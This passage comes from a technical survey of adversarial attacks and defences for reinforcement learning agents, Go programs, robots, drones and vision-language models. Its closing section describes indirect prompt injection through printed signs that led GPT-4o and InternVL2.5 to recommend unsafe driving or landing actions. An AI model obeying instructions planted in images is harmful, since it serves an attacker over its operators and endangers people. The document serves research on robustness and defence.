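Query attacks need no training data and no guess about the target's design. They also avoid the drop in success that occurs when an attack built on one model is used against another. In digital tests on small images, Chen and colleagues' query attack produced the attacker's chosen label in 96.8% to 98.9% of attempts. Attacks built on a substitute model trained on the target's answers succeeded in 5.3% to 26.7%, even though the substitute had the same architecture as the target.

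In return, the attacker needs continuing access to the target, because a query attack starts again for each new image or object, while training a substitute takes queries only at the start. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) adds that heavy querying is costly and easily raises alarms, and uses transfer attacks against driving systems instead. Andriushchenko and colleagues mention attacks that combine the two approaches by using a substitute's gradients to choose which directions to query. This saves queries but requires training the substitute.

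When a system's outputs can't be read, which Chen and colleagues call the "no-box" setting, an attacker has to develop the pattern on a substitute and rely on it transferring to the target. The substitute might be a related product that can be queried, such as an online service from the same supplier.

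## Reinforcement learning agents attacked through their observations

A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards, without being given the correct actions, so an attacker measures success by how much reward the agent loses. Many wrong actions lose no reward. In the video game Pong, the paddle's direction hardly matters while the ball is far away, but one wrong move as the ball arrives loses the point. Because errors build on one another, an attacker can also lead the agent step by step into a bad position.

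The 2025 survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists altering observations among the most studied attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents. In the experiments below, the attacker edits the data as it passes from the game or simulator to the policy.

### Small changes in four Atari games

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues trained agents to play Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders from the screen. The policy received the last four frames as 84-by-84-pixel greyscale images, with brightness values from 0 to 1.

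They used three training algorithms. DQN estimates the total future reward of each possible action, called its Q-value, and picks the action with the highest Q-value. TRPO and A3C train a network that outputs a probability for each action. They trained five policies for every combination of game and algorithm and kept up to three of the best. Each result is the average reward over ten rollouts, or runs of the policy in the game.

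The fast gradient sign method needs a correct label, which a game does not supply. Huang and colleagues therefore used the agent's preferred action as the label, assuming that the agent played well.

DQN needed an extra step. It always picks the top action, and a tiny change to the input usually leaves that choice as it was, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. For the attack only, the team converted the Q-values for an observation x into probabilities that vary smoothly:

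P(a) = exp(Q(x, a)) / Σ_b exp(Q(x, b))

In many cases, changing each pixel value by ε = 0.001 cut the agent's reward by half or more. This change is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image, so saving the altered frame in that format would erase it.

The team also tried concentrating the same total change in a few pixels. Four frames contain 28,224 values, so ε = 0.001 allows a total change of about 28, enough to turn 28 values from black to white. At equal ε, this version lowered rewards the most. In one Pong example, the attack added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed.

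Agents trained with DQN were the most vulnerable, especially to the version of the attack that changes every pixel slightly. The comparison used few policies, and some combinations of algorithm and game, such as A3C on Seaquest, produced only one policy good enough to test.

The attack weakened as the attacker knew less about the target. Perturbations computed on a different policy trained with the same algorithm did less damage than those computed on the target itself, and perturbations computed on a policy trained with a different algorithm did less still. Even those from a different algorithm significantly lowered the reward in most games, particularly at larger ε. The few-pixel version remained almost as effective in most combinations, perhaps because any agent that has learned to follow the ball will also follow a fake ball.

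### Choosing the moment

Huang and colleagues attacked every frame. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wanted to attack less often, to make detection harder. An episode of L steps offers 2^L ways to choose which steps to attack, far too many to try, so they used a simple rule based on how strongly the agent prefers one action:

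c(s) = max_a π(a|s) − min_a π(a|s), and attack only if c(s) ≥ β

Here π(a|s) is the probability the policy gives action a in state s, and β is a threshold. If the agent gives its three actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, c is 0.88. If it gives them 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, c is 0.03, and the attacker waits. For DQN, the probabilities again come from the Q-values.

When the rule triggers, the attack pushes the agent towards the action it is least likely to take, changing each pixel by at most about 0.007, or just under two brightness levels. Across five Atari games, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the reward as much, on average, as attacking all of them. The rule is only a rough guide because it measures how sure the agent is, not how much reward a mistake would lose.

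### Steering the agent to a chosen state

Lin and colleagues also tried to bring the agent to a particular state, as an attacker might steer a car into an obstacle:

1. Train a network on recordings of the game to predict the screen that a given sequence of actions would produce.
2. Sample 2,000 action sequences, keep the 400 whose predicted endings come closest to the target, and sample new sequences that resemble these. Repeat, then choose the best.
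3. Alter the current frame so that the agent takes the first action in that sequence.
4. Look at the real frame that follows and plan again.

The team's targets were screens that random play had reached from the same starting point. When the target was fewer than 40 steps away, the agent ended up close to it more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. The attack did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate. Lin and colleagues did not report how often an agent would have come that close without the attack.

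### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave these attacks a common mathematical form. The usual model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states S, a set of actions A and a reward function R. The transition probability p(s′|s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

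The state-adversarial version adds a set B(s) for each state, containing the observations that an attacker may substitute for s. An adversary ν picks one of them:

- the agent draws its action from π(a | ν(s)), where ν(s) is in B(s)
- the environment moves on according to p(s′ | s, a)

The second line still contains the true state s. In Pong, the ball stays where it is, whatever the agent sees.

Zhang and colleagues used a three-state example to show how much this changes. The agent earns one point per step for taking action 2 in the first state or action 1 in either of the other two. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an agent that always acts correctly earns a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The attacker in the example can make the agent observe any state in place of the true one.

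| Policy | Reward without attack | Reward under the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| Right action for the observed state | 100 | 0 |
| Random choice between the actions | 50 | 50 |
| Always action 1 | 0 from the first state, 100 from the others | The same |

The attacker defeats the first policy by swapping the observations of the first and second states. Random choice ignores the observation, so false observations cannot hurt it. No policy can guarantee both 100 from the second state and 50 from the first, so no single policy is best from every state, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has a policy that is.

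### Why the best attack has to be learned

Once the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker faces a reinforcement learning problem too. The attacker's action is the false observation, and the attacker's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The agent and the game together form the environment. Under the best attack, the agent's expected future reward V satisfies:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a|ŝ) · Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

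An attack that treats each frame separately ignores the last term, γ · V(s′). Suppose one false observation makes the agent lose 2 points now, while another has no immediate effect on its score but puts it beside a trap that will make it lose 10 points at the next step. With γ = 0.99, the second is worth 9.9 points to the attacker.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trained a neural network to attack agents through their observations. The targets were simulated robots that had learned to move with PPO, a widely used training algorithm, and whose observations were short lists of numbers rather than images. The attack made some robots move backwards. Learning it takes many runs against the agent but doesn't require the agent's gradients.

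The team also showed that agents without neural networks can have the same weakness. An agent on a small grid followed a table of the best action for each square, yet it repeatedly walked into a trap when the attacker could shift its observed position by one square. A policy with a memory of past observations almost completely overcame the attack.

Learning to attack is harder when the observation is an image, because the attacker has to choose thousands of pixel values at each step. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) splits the task between a learned component, which chooses how the agent's behaviour should change, and a gradient method, which finds the perturbation that causes that change. In Pong, the attack reduced a DQN agent's score from 21 to −21, the worst possible, with pixel changes of 0.0002, or a twentieth of a brightness level. The gradient method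 requires full knowledge of the agent's policy.

### Training agents to resist

Training the agent on attacked observations is the obvious defence, but it can make the agent perform much worse even when nothing is attacking it. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the observations in half of the training steps, the simulated one-legged robot Hopper earned a reward of only 174 in tests without an attack, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why such training is difficult in general. Perturbations compound over time, so attacks that are too strong can leave the agent nothing to learn from, while it learns little from weak ones.

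Zhang and colleagues instead penalised policies that react strongly to small changes in the observation. They justified this with a bound on the reward an attacker can take away:

largest loss over all states ≤ α · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

The total variation distance, D_TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of actions. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) corrected the constant to α = 2 · max|R| / (1 − γ)².

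The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 20,000, yet the agent can never lose more than 200. The bound therefore helps only if D_TV stays below 1%. It supplies a reason for the penalty more than a practical guarantee. The training loss becomes:

loss = ordinary loss + κ · Σ_s max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

D measures the difference between the two action distributions, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. The program either estimates the maximum by gradient search or calculates an upper limit that covers every allowed observation. The second method can also prove that an action will not change. In the game Pong, it proved this for every action in the test against changes of up to one brightness level, but in RoadRunner it did so for only 47.5%. Proof that an action is stable does not generally establish how much reward the agent will collect.

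The 2021 paper added alternating training, in which the agent and a learned attacker take turns improving. Sun and colleagues also trained agents this way, using their own attack. The table gives average rewards for Ant, a simulated robot, and every result uses the same limit on the perturbation.

| Training | No attack | Strongest attack from 2020 | Learned attack | Sun and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
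| Ordinary PPO | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
| Penalty | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Penalty, memory and alternating training | 5,359 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Alternating training with Sun and colleagues' attack | 5,469 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

The second and third agents looked robust until a stronger attack appeared. The fourth performed best under attack, but its training had included the attack in the last column.

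### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training leaves agents vulnerable because it minimises the average error over states. The average can be low even when a few states have large errors, and attackers look for those states. The paper's method, CAR, approximately minimises the largest error instead. In a direct comparison on Pong, agents trained to minimise the average error scored −21 under attack, while those trained to minimise the largest error scored 21.

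Li and colleagues also argue that an agent can be robust without losing reward, as long as the attacker cannot make one state look like another that calls for a different action. The three-state example violates this condition, but they contend that very few states in complex tasks do.

The next table shows their results for four simulated robots. Each cell gives the reward without an attack, then the reward under the worst of six attacks. RADIAL limits how much an attack can raise the training loss, and WocaR estimates the worst-case reward with an extra network.

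| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,081 → 79 | 4,622 → 336 | 5,048 → −213 | 5,381 → −3,107 |
| Zhang and colleagues' penalty | 3,518 → 1,286 | 4,875 → 997 | 4,780 → 1,443 | 5,367 → 2,355 |
| RADIAL | 3,254 → 993 | 2,531 → 426 | 4,739 → 1,327 | 4,358 → 2,364 |
| WocaR | 3,629 → 1,171 | 4,226 → 1,064 | 4,723 → 2,270 | 4,069 → 1,830 |
| CAR | 3,711 → 1,652 | 4,755 → 4,303 | 5,053 → 4,860 | 5,029 → 3,099 |

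CAR kept 96% of HalfCheetah's reward under attack but less than half of Hopper's. Without an attack, it did at least as well as ordinary training on three of the four robots, which fits the claim that agents can be made robust with almost no loss of reward in normal conditions.

These worst cases are only the worst among the attacks that the researchers tried. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* that the attacker settings that do the most damage to one agent often fail against another, so testing with a small set of attackers can make an agent look safer than it is. They tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers, where earlier studies typically used 30 to 200. Their method, Advis, estimates the reward under attack from runs already collected during ordinary training, giving more weight to actions that an attack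 would make more likely. They report that Advis achieved better worst-case rewards than earlier methods under this harder test.

### What the attacker has to control

To carry out these attacks, someone would need to intercept and alter each observation between the sensor and the policy. A printed pattern cannot change with every frame, and a camera with 8-bit output cannot record changes of a quarter or a twentieth of a brightness level. For the simulated robots, the attacker would have to falsify the robots' internal readings.

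The defences have similar limits. Li and colleagues trained their Atari agents against changes of one brightness level per pixel. In RoadRunner, their CAR agent scored 49,398 without an attack and 49,456 under an attack of that size, but 15,592 when the attack could change each pixel by up to five levels. A patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount. Huang and colleagues suggested that paint on a road might confuse a car's lane-following policy, but they tested only edited game frames.

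## Reinforcement learning agents attacked through their surroundings

An attacker who cannot intercept an agent's observations can still change what its sensors record, by leaving a patterned object in view, controlling another agent in the same environment, or disturbing the agent's body and sensors. A patterned object resembles the printed patches that fool classifiers, but attacking an agent this way is harder because the agent keeps moving and correcting itself. The object has to push a series of actions in a harmful direction.

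### A fixed pattern beside a simulated road

Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*, designed a pattern that steers a simulated car into a state the attacker has chosen, such as off the road to the right. The pattern lies beside the track and never changes. The car is the agent in a simple racing game. Its policy receives greyscale views of the track from above and controls steering, acceleration and braking. The team solved:

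minimise over p: Σₜ ‖oₜ − o_target‖², for t = 1 to 25

Here p is the pattern, oₜ is the view at time step t without the pattern, and o_target is a picture of the scene with the car where the attacker wants it. The pattern affects this sum only by changing the policy's input, which changes the action and therefore the next view.

To find out how to adjust the pattern, the attacker has to trace this chain backwards through all 25 steps. The team therefore trained a neural network to imitate the game by predicting the next view from the current view and the action. They collected its training data by adding random noise to the car's actions, because a successful attack takes the car to places it would not normally visit. The optimisation then works as follows:

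1. Start from a fixed state and draw the pattern where it would appear in the current view.
2. Feed this view to the policy, which picks an action.
3. Use the network to predict the next view, and measure how far it is from the target picture.
4. Carry out the action in the game and return to the drawing step, until 25 steps have passed.
5. Add up the 25 distances, trace the gradient back to the pattern and adjust it.

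The program repeated this 1,000 times. As in EOT, one pattern has to work across many views, but here the pattern also affects which views come next.

The table shows how the pattern changed the reward that the car collected over the 25 steps.

| Normal behaviour | Random pattern | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Drives straight | 0% | −17.7% |
| Turns left | 0% | −32.3% |
| Turns right | −10.7% | −32.2% |

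In all three scenarios, the optimised pattern brought the car to roughly the chosen place, but not facing the chosen direction. On the straight track, the car ended up partly off the road, while the target picture showed it completely off.

The attack was weaker when the pattern was farther from the track and partly out of view. Extending the attack from 25 to 30 steps also made it less accurate, because the car drove past the pattern.

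Buddareddygari and colleagues had full knowledge of the policy, optimised each pattern for a single starting state, and ran the whole test in simulation. The overhead view avoided most of the changes in scale and perspective that a car's own camera would record.

### An object that attracts a robot arm

Keeping the object in view is harder when the camera is mounted on a robot's wrist and moves with the arm. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, solved this by making the object attract the arm. They attacked a policy trained by reinforcement learning to guide a gripper to a can of soup. The attacker places a mustard bottle with an optimised texture nearby and minimises:

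loss = (1 − cos φ) + 0.1 · distance + 0.01 · saliency term

The angle φ is between the direction the gripper is about to point and the direction of the bottle. The distance is measured from the gripper's next position to the bottle. The saliency term makes the bottle, rather than the can, the part of the image that most affects the policy's action. If the arm follows the bottle, the bottle stays in view and grows larger in the image.

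The team averaged the loss over many starting positions, with the gripper 25 to 80 centimetres from the bottle. They began with distant views, which show only coarse features, and then used closer views to refine the detail. This order avoids having to meet the conflicting requirements of near and far views at the same time.

Lee and colleagues report that their attack also works in the real world and against policies they had not designed the texture for. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) reports that printed patches disrupted a real robot's manipulation tasks. Both results are for robot arms, and Buddareddygari and colleagues did not test their roadside pattern on a real vehicle.

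### Opponents that win by falling over

An attacker who controls another agent can use that agent's body as the adversarial pattern. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), using games between two simulated robots. Each robot observes the positions of its opponent's joints. The attacker cannot edit the victim's observations directly, but can change them by moving the robot it controls.

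The victims had learned by playing against earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. Because their policies stayed fixed during the attack, the attacker could use ordinary reinforcement learning, as in the learned attacks on observations, with a reward for winning and a penalty for losing or drawing. The attacker needed no access to the victims' parameters. The adversaries trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the victims' training.

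In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To check the cause, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's information about the blocker with a fixed, typical starting position. The same blocker then almost never won.

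| Runner | Normal blocker wins | Adversarial blocker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Observes the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Cannot observe the blocker | 78% | 1% |

As expected, the runner did worse against a normal blocker when it could not see it, but it became almost unbeatable when it could not see the adversary. The adversary must therefore have won through what the runner observed and not by physically blocking it. Strange behaviour alone was not enough, since blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games.

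The method was less successful when the adversary had less freedom. In sumo wrestling between humanoid robots, a player who falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre. One victim fell over in 88% of games trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary did worse than normal opponents. It also won far less often when both wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues attribute the lower win rate to the attacker controlling fewer of the victim's inputs, 15 numbers instead of 24. But four-legged robots are also harder to topple, which could explain some of the difference.

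Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Runners that also trained against the normal blocker kept most of their ordinary skill. The team then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the original. They won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, so the retraining may have fixed the original confusion but left the runner vulnerable to this more ordinary tactic.

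An attacker can also be a bystander that takes no part in the victim's task, as Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) showed in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The victim's reward is private, so they trained the bystanders on visible signs of the victim's failure, such as damage or delays. The bystanders cut victims' win rates by 87% to 96% on four maps of the video game StarCraft II, and by 80% and 40% in two simulated driving scenes. The driving results are harder to interpret, because rewarding delay encourages a bystander to get in the way. Hiding the bystander from the victim, as Gleave and colleagues did with the blocker, would show how much of the effect came from confusion.

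### Beating a superhuman Go program

The simulated robots were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested that possibility on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and it plays better when it examines more positions per move.

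The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its parameters. They trained a program of the same general type as KataGo, but it learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo, and its search used KataGo's network to choose KataGo's moves. They trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved.

The first adversary beat KataGo playing without search in 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack completely. Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against KataGo with the rule in place, and the adversary found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%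 until one move before the capture.

The table shows how often this cyclic attack beat KataGo without the passing rule.

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions per move. More search helps, but it is not a practical defence because examining 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

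The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, so it must exploit a specific weakness in KataGo. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. But a human can copy the strategy without any computation. One of the paper's co-authors, an expert player, learned it from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. Other players have used the strategy against several more leading Go programs. The trained adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

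### Attempts to defend Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from cyclic positions. The original adversary soon lost all 50 test games against an updated version that examined 32 positions per move. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network examining 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, because KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks process groups of stones too locally to handle large rings. The team trained new adversaries against each defended program.

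| Defence | Attack | Positions examined per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in training, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic positions in training, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| More adversarial positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
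| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This weakness does not involve rings of stones, so fixing the cyclic weakness alone would not make KataGo secure.

The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds of training, the separately trained adversary won often when KataGo examined 512 positions but rarely when it examined 4,096. The adversary from the final round still won 42% of games when KataGo examined far more positions. Training that adversary took 26% of the computing power used to train the defended program.

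The transformer result rules out convolutional networks as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program trains only against an opponent with the same weaknesses. Humans find the different cyclic attacks similar and equally easy to stop, but the defended programs did not generalise from one to the next.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power. A program trained on enough different attacks might therefore become secure, but finding those attacks takes much more. In the nine-round defence, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. They suggest finding attacks faster, training against a wider variety of opponents, or updating the program while it is under attack.

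### Unbalancing a four-legged robot

A walking robot can fail even when no one is attacking it, if a push, a sudden command and a sensor error coincide. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained an attacker to find such combinations. Their main target was a controller that had rarely failed while guiding a four-legged robot in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots that explore underground.

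The attacker is itself a reinforcement learning policy. It loses a point for every step the robot stays up and gains small rewards for tilting the robot, shaking it, or overloading its motors. Reversing the robot's own reward did not work because the attacker learned to make the robot walk badly instead of fall.

Without further constraints, the attacker tends to switch abruptly between the largest values allowed in opposite directions, which real sensor errors rarely do. The team therefore added a smoothness penalty to its training:

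penalty = λ · ‖W₁‖∞ · ‖W₂‖∞ · …

Each W holds the weights of one layer of the attacker's network. The norm ‖W‖∞ limits how much that layer can enlarge a difference between two inputs. If three layers have norms of 2, 3 and 1.5, a change in the robot's state can change the attacker's output by at most 2 × 3 × 1.5 = 9 times that amount. Keeping the product small makes the attack change gradually as the robot moves.

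Shi and colleagues also limited the attack to conditions that a robot might meet in use:

| What the attacker changes | Largest change |
|---|---|
| Commanded speed, forwards or sideways | 0.5 metres per second |
| Commanded turning rate | 0.5 radians per second |
| Error in the measured orientation | 3° |
| Force on the feet | 15 newtons |

Each value could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds, so going from zero to the maximum took at least 0.2 seconds. The 3° limit matches the largest errors measured when the real robot walked on a flat indoor floor, and errors outdoors tend to be larger. Within these limits, no single type of disturbance could make the robot fall in simulation, but any two types together could.

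The test on the real robot left out the forces because the team could not reproduce them accurately. Given false commands, the robot lost its balance with orientation errors of up to 3° but remained standing when the errors stayed within 2°, both as the simulation had predicted. The test shows that the weakness is real, but Shi and colleagues introduced the commands and errors themselves. An outsider would need some way to cause both at the right moments.

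Ordinary testing can miss such weaknesses. With a simpler controller, the simulated robot never fell in 1,000 trials of each of four standard push tests, but the learned attacker toppled it every time with pushes in the same range. The team also gave 100 volunteers with a robotics background five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with joysticks, and only three succeeded.

The team then retrained the competition controller in simulation, with a 5% chance of facing the learned attacker in place of random disturbances. A newly trained attacker failed to topple the robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The real robot also withstood this attack while an operator disturbed it further. Retraining barely affected how accurately the robot followed commands.

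This result is better than that of any Go defence, perhaps because the attacker had much less freedom. Successful attacks may still remain. In a separate experiment with the simpler controller, retraining against pushes from one side left the robot vulnerable to pushes from the other until another round of attack and retraining fixed this.

### Defences for drones

Attackers can disturb a drone's sensors from outside, for example by broadcasting false GPS signals or using sound to shake its gyroscope. In *ARMOR*, Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a drone controller to withstand such attacks. Its policy receives a 20-number summary of the drone's state instead of raw sensor readings.

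During training, a "teacher" network produces this summary using information available only in the simulator, such as which sensor is under attack and how wrong its readings are. A "student" network, which the drone uses in flight, then learns to produce the same summary from only the last 200 steps of sensor data. The history helps because a false reading may look plausible on its own but not fit the drone's recent movement.

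Dash and colleagues compared ARMOR with adversarial training, in which the controller learns alongside an attacker. They counted a mission as successful if the drone came within 5 metres of its goal.

| Attack in the test | Success, adversarial training | Success, ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on each of five sensors | 78% to 92% | 83% to 94% |
| GPS errors that grow gradually | 63.2% | 80.7% |
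| Gyroscope, after training only on GPS attacks | 0% | 60% |
| GPS, after training only on gyroscope attacks | 5% | 70% |

ARMOR's advantage was small when the controller had trained on the same kinds of attack and large when it had not. This matters because a manufacturer cannot anticipate every attack.

ARMOR protects only the policy's inputs. In *ASGARD*, Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026) considered an attacker who has broken into the drone's software and alters commands after the policy issues them. This attack does not come through the surroundings, and it leaves the policy's inputs looking normal. ASGARD adds a small network between the policy and the motors. The network compares each command with the drone's recent movement and its expected next state, then passes on a corrected command.

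When the attack altered one of the four command values, ASGARD completed 95% of missions on average, compared with about 50% for ARMOR. When it altered all four, ASGARD completed 67% and ARMOR none. ARMOR was not built to check commands after the policy issues them, so the comparison mainly shows the value of doing so. ASGARD's protection against unfamiliar attacks was uneven. After training only on attacks on the gain command, which scales the drone's speed, it completed 96% of missions under attacks on thrust but 44% under attacks on pitch.

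Both teams tested their defences on a single type of simulated drone, using preset patterns of error. Neither trained a new attacker against the finished controller, the method Tseng and colleagues used to defeat each of the Go defences.

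## Signs and patches against vision-language models and robots

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Engineers have begun using these models to choose actions for drones and driving systems, and some robots run on variants that output movements directly. An attacker can attack these models through the camera in two ways. Printed words can act as instructions because the model can read them, and a pattern with no readable content can disturb the model's internal representation of the scene, much as earlier patches disturbed object detectors.

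### Words that enter through the camera

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe a vision-language model as three connected parts:

answer = L(V(image), T(prompt))

A vision-language model uses a vision encoder to turn the image into a list of vectors, and it turns the operator's written prompt into another list. Its language model then processes both lists together and writes the answer. If the image contains a sign, the language model may treat the sign's words as a command, because it receives them along with the operator's prompt. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker hides the instruction in material that the model processes.

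According to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection can probably never be ruled out completely, because language models cannot reliably tell legitimate instructions from malicious ones. Nor can a vehicle ignore all text, because it sometimes has to obey a sign held up by a road worker.

### Printed signs for drones and cars

Burbano's team, which includes Alvaro Cardenas of the University of California, Santa Cruz, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller, openly available InternVL2.5. The attacker knows the operator's prompt but can otherwise only submit images and read the model's answers.

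The attack first builds a list of about ten short phrases. A second language model writes a phrase, receives feedback on how often it changed the target's answer, and writes another. A search program then tries combinations of phrase, letter colour and background colour, keeps the best and samples more like them. The search maximises the number of images for which the target gives the attacker's chosen answer, so a single sign has to work across many views, as in EOT.

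The team tried the signs on three tasks. In the first, a drone had to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, and the sign was on the crowded one. In the second, a drone tracking system called CloudTrack had to find a police car, and the attacker labelled a civilian car "POLICE SANTA CRUZ". In the third, a driving system called DriveLM had to choose a command such as braking or turning. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer when the team digitally added the signs to images that the search had not used.

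| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

InternVL2.5 often gave the attacker's answer even when no sign was present, so the sign accounts for only about 18 of the 51 percentage points in the driving task. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's larger change to its better reading of text. If they are right, an improvement in an ordinary ability made this attack easier. Both models date from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

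The wording mattered more than the colours. In the landing task with GPT-4o, a poorly chosen phrase in optimised colours worked 6.3% of the time, while well-chosen phrases in plain colours worked 25.5%. Optimising both raised the rate to 72.8%. In the driving task, signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked, as did the mixed phrase "Turn izquierda", which an English-speaking passer-by might not recognise as a command.

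### From edited images to paper signs

To test printed signs, the team put a small robot car behind another, so that the right command was to stop. They attached a sign to the front car or placed it to one side, and photographed the scene through the rear car's camera in varied light. They recorded how often the model answered that the car should proceed.

With GPT-4o, the rate rose from 4.3% without a sign to 87.8% with the sign on the car in front and 92.5% with the sign to one side. With InternVL2.5, it rose from 17.4% to 54.3% and 42.1% for the same two positions. One GPT-4o answer included a warning that the car could hit something if it moved forward, but still recommended proceeding because the sign suggested it was safe.

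These percentages count commands given in response to photographs, not collisions. The comparison photos lacked the object that carried the sign, and the team did not test a blank sign or one with irrelevant words. Still, GPT-4o's explanation referred to the words on the sign, so the text was probably the main cause.

The team tested a complete flight only in simulation. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. When the debris-covered roof had a sign reading "Safe to land", the drone landed there in 92% of runs.

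The same team also tried a conventional patch on the landing task, optimising it with full access to a third model, LLaVA-v1.6. A patch covering 5.5% of the image raised the attacker's success rate from 0% to 10%, and one covering 64% raised it to 40%. The team suggests that the model's step-by-step reasoning makes its final answer harder to control with a patch. But the team tested the signs on different models, so these results do not show that words are generally a stronger attack than patches.

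### Patterns that imitate a stop sign

A pattern can work better if it targets the model's representation of the image instead of its final answer. *PhysPatch* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to make models report a stop sign that was not there. The researchers had no access to the target models' parameters, so they built each patch using three versions of CLIP, a widely used image encoder, and relied on its effect transferring to the target models.

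The program compares the patched street scene with a generated picture of a stop sign and minimises:

loss = Σᵢ [1 − cos(gᵢ(patched), gᵢ(sign))] + Σᵢ [1 − cos(fᵢ(patched), fᵢ(sign))]

The sums run over the three encoders. The vector gᵢ summarises the whole picture, and fᵢ is a compressed description of its parts. Lowering the loss aligns the two sets of vectors, so the encoders represent the street scene more like a stop sign. GPT-4o suggests a physically plausible place for the patch, such as an existing surface. The patch shrinks during optimisation to about 1% of the image.

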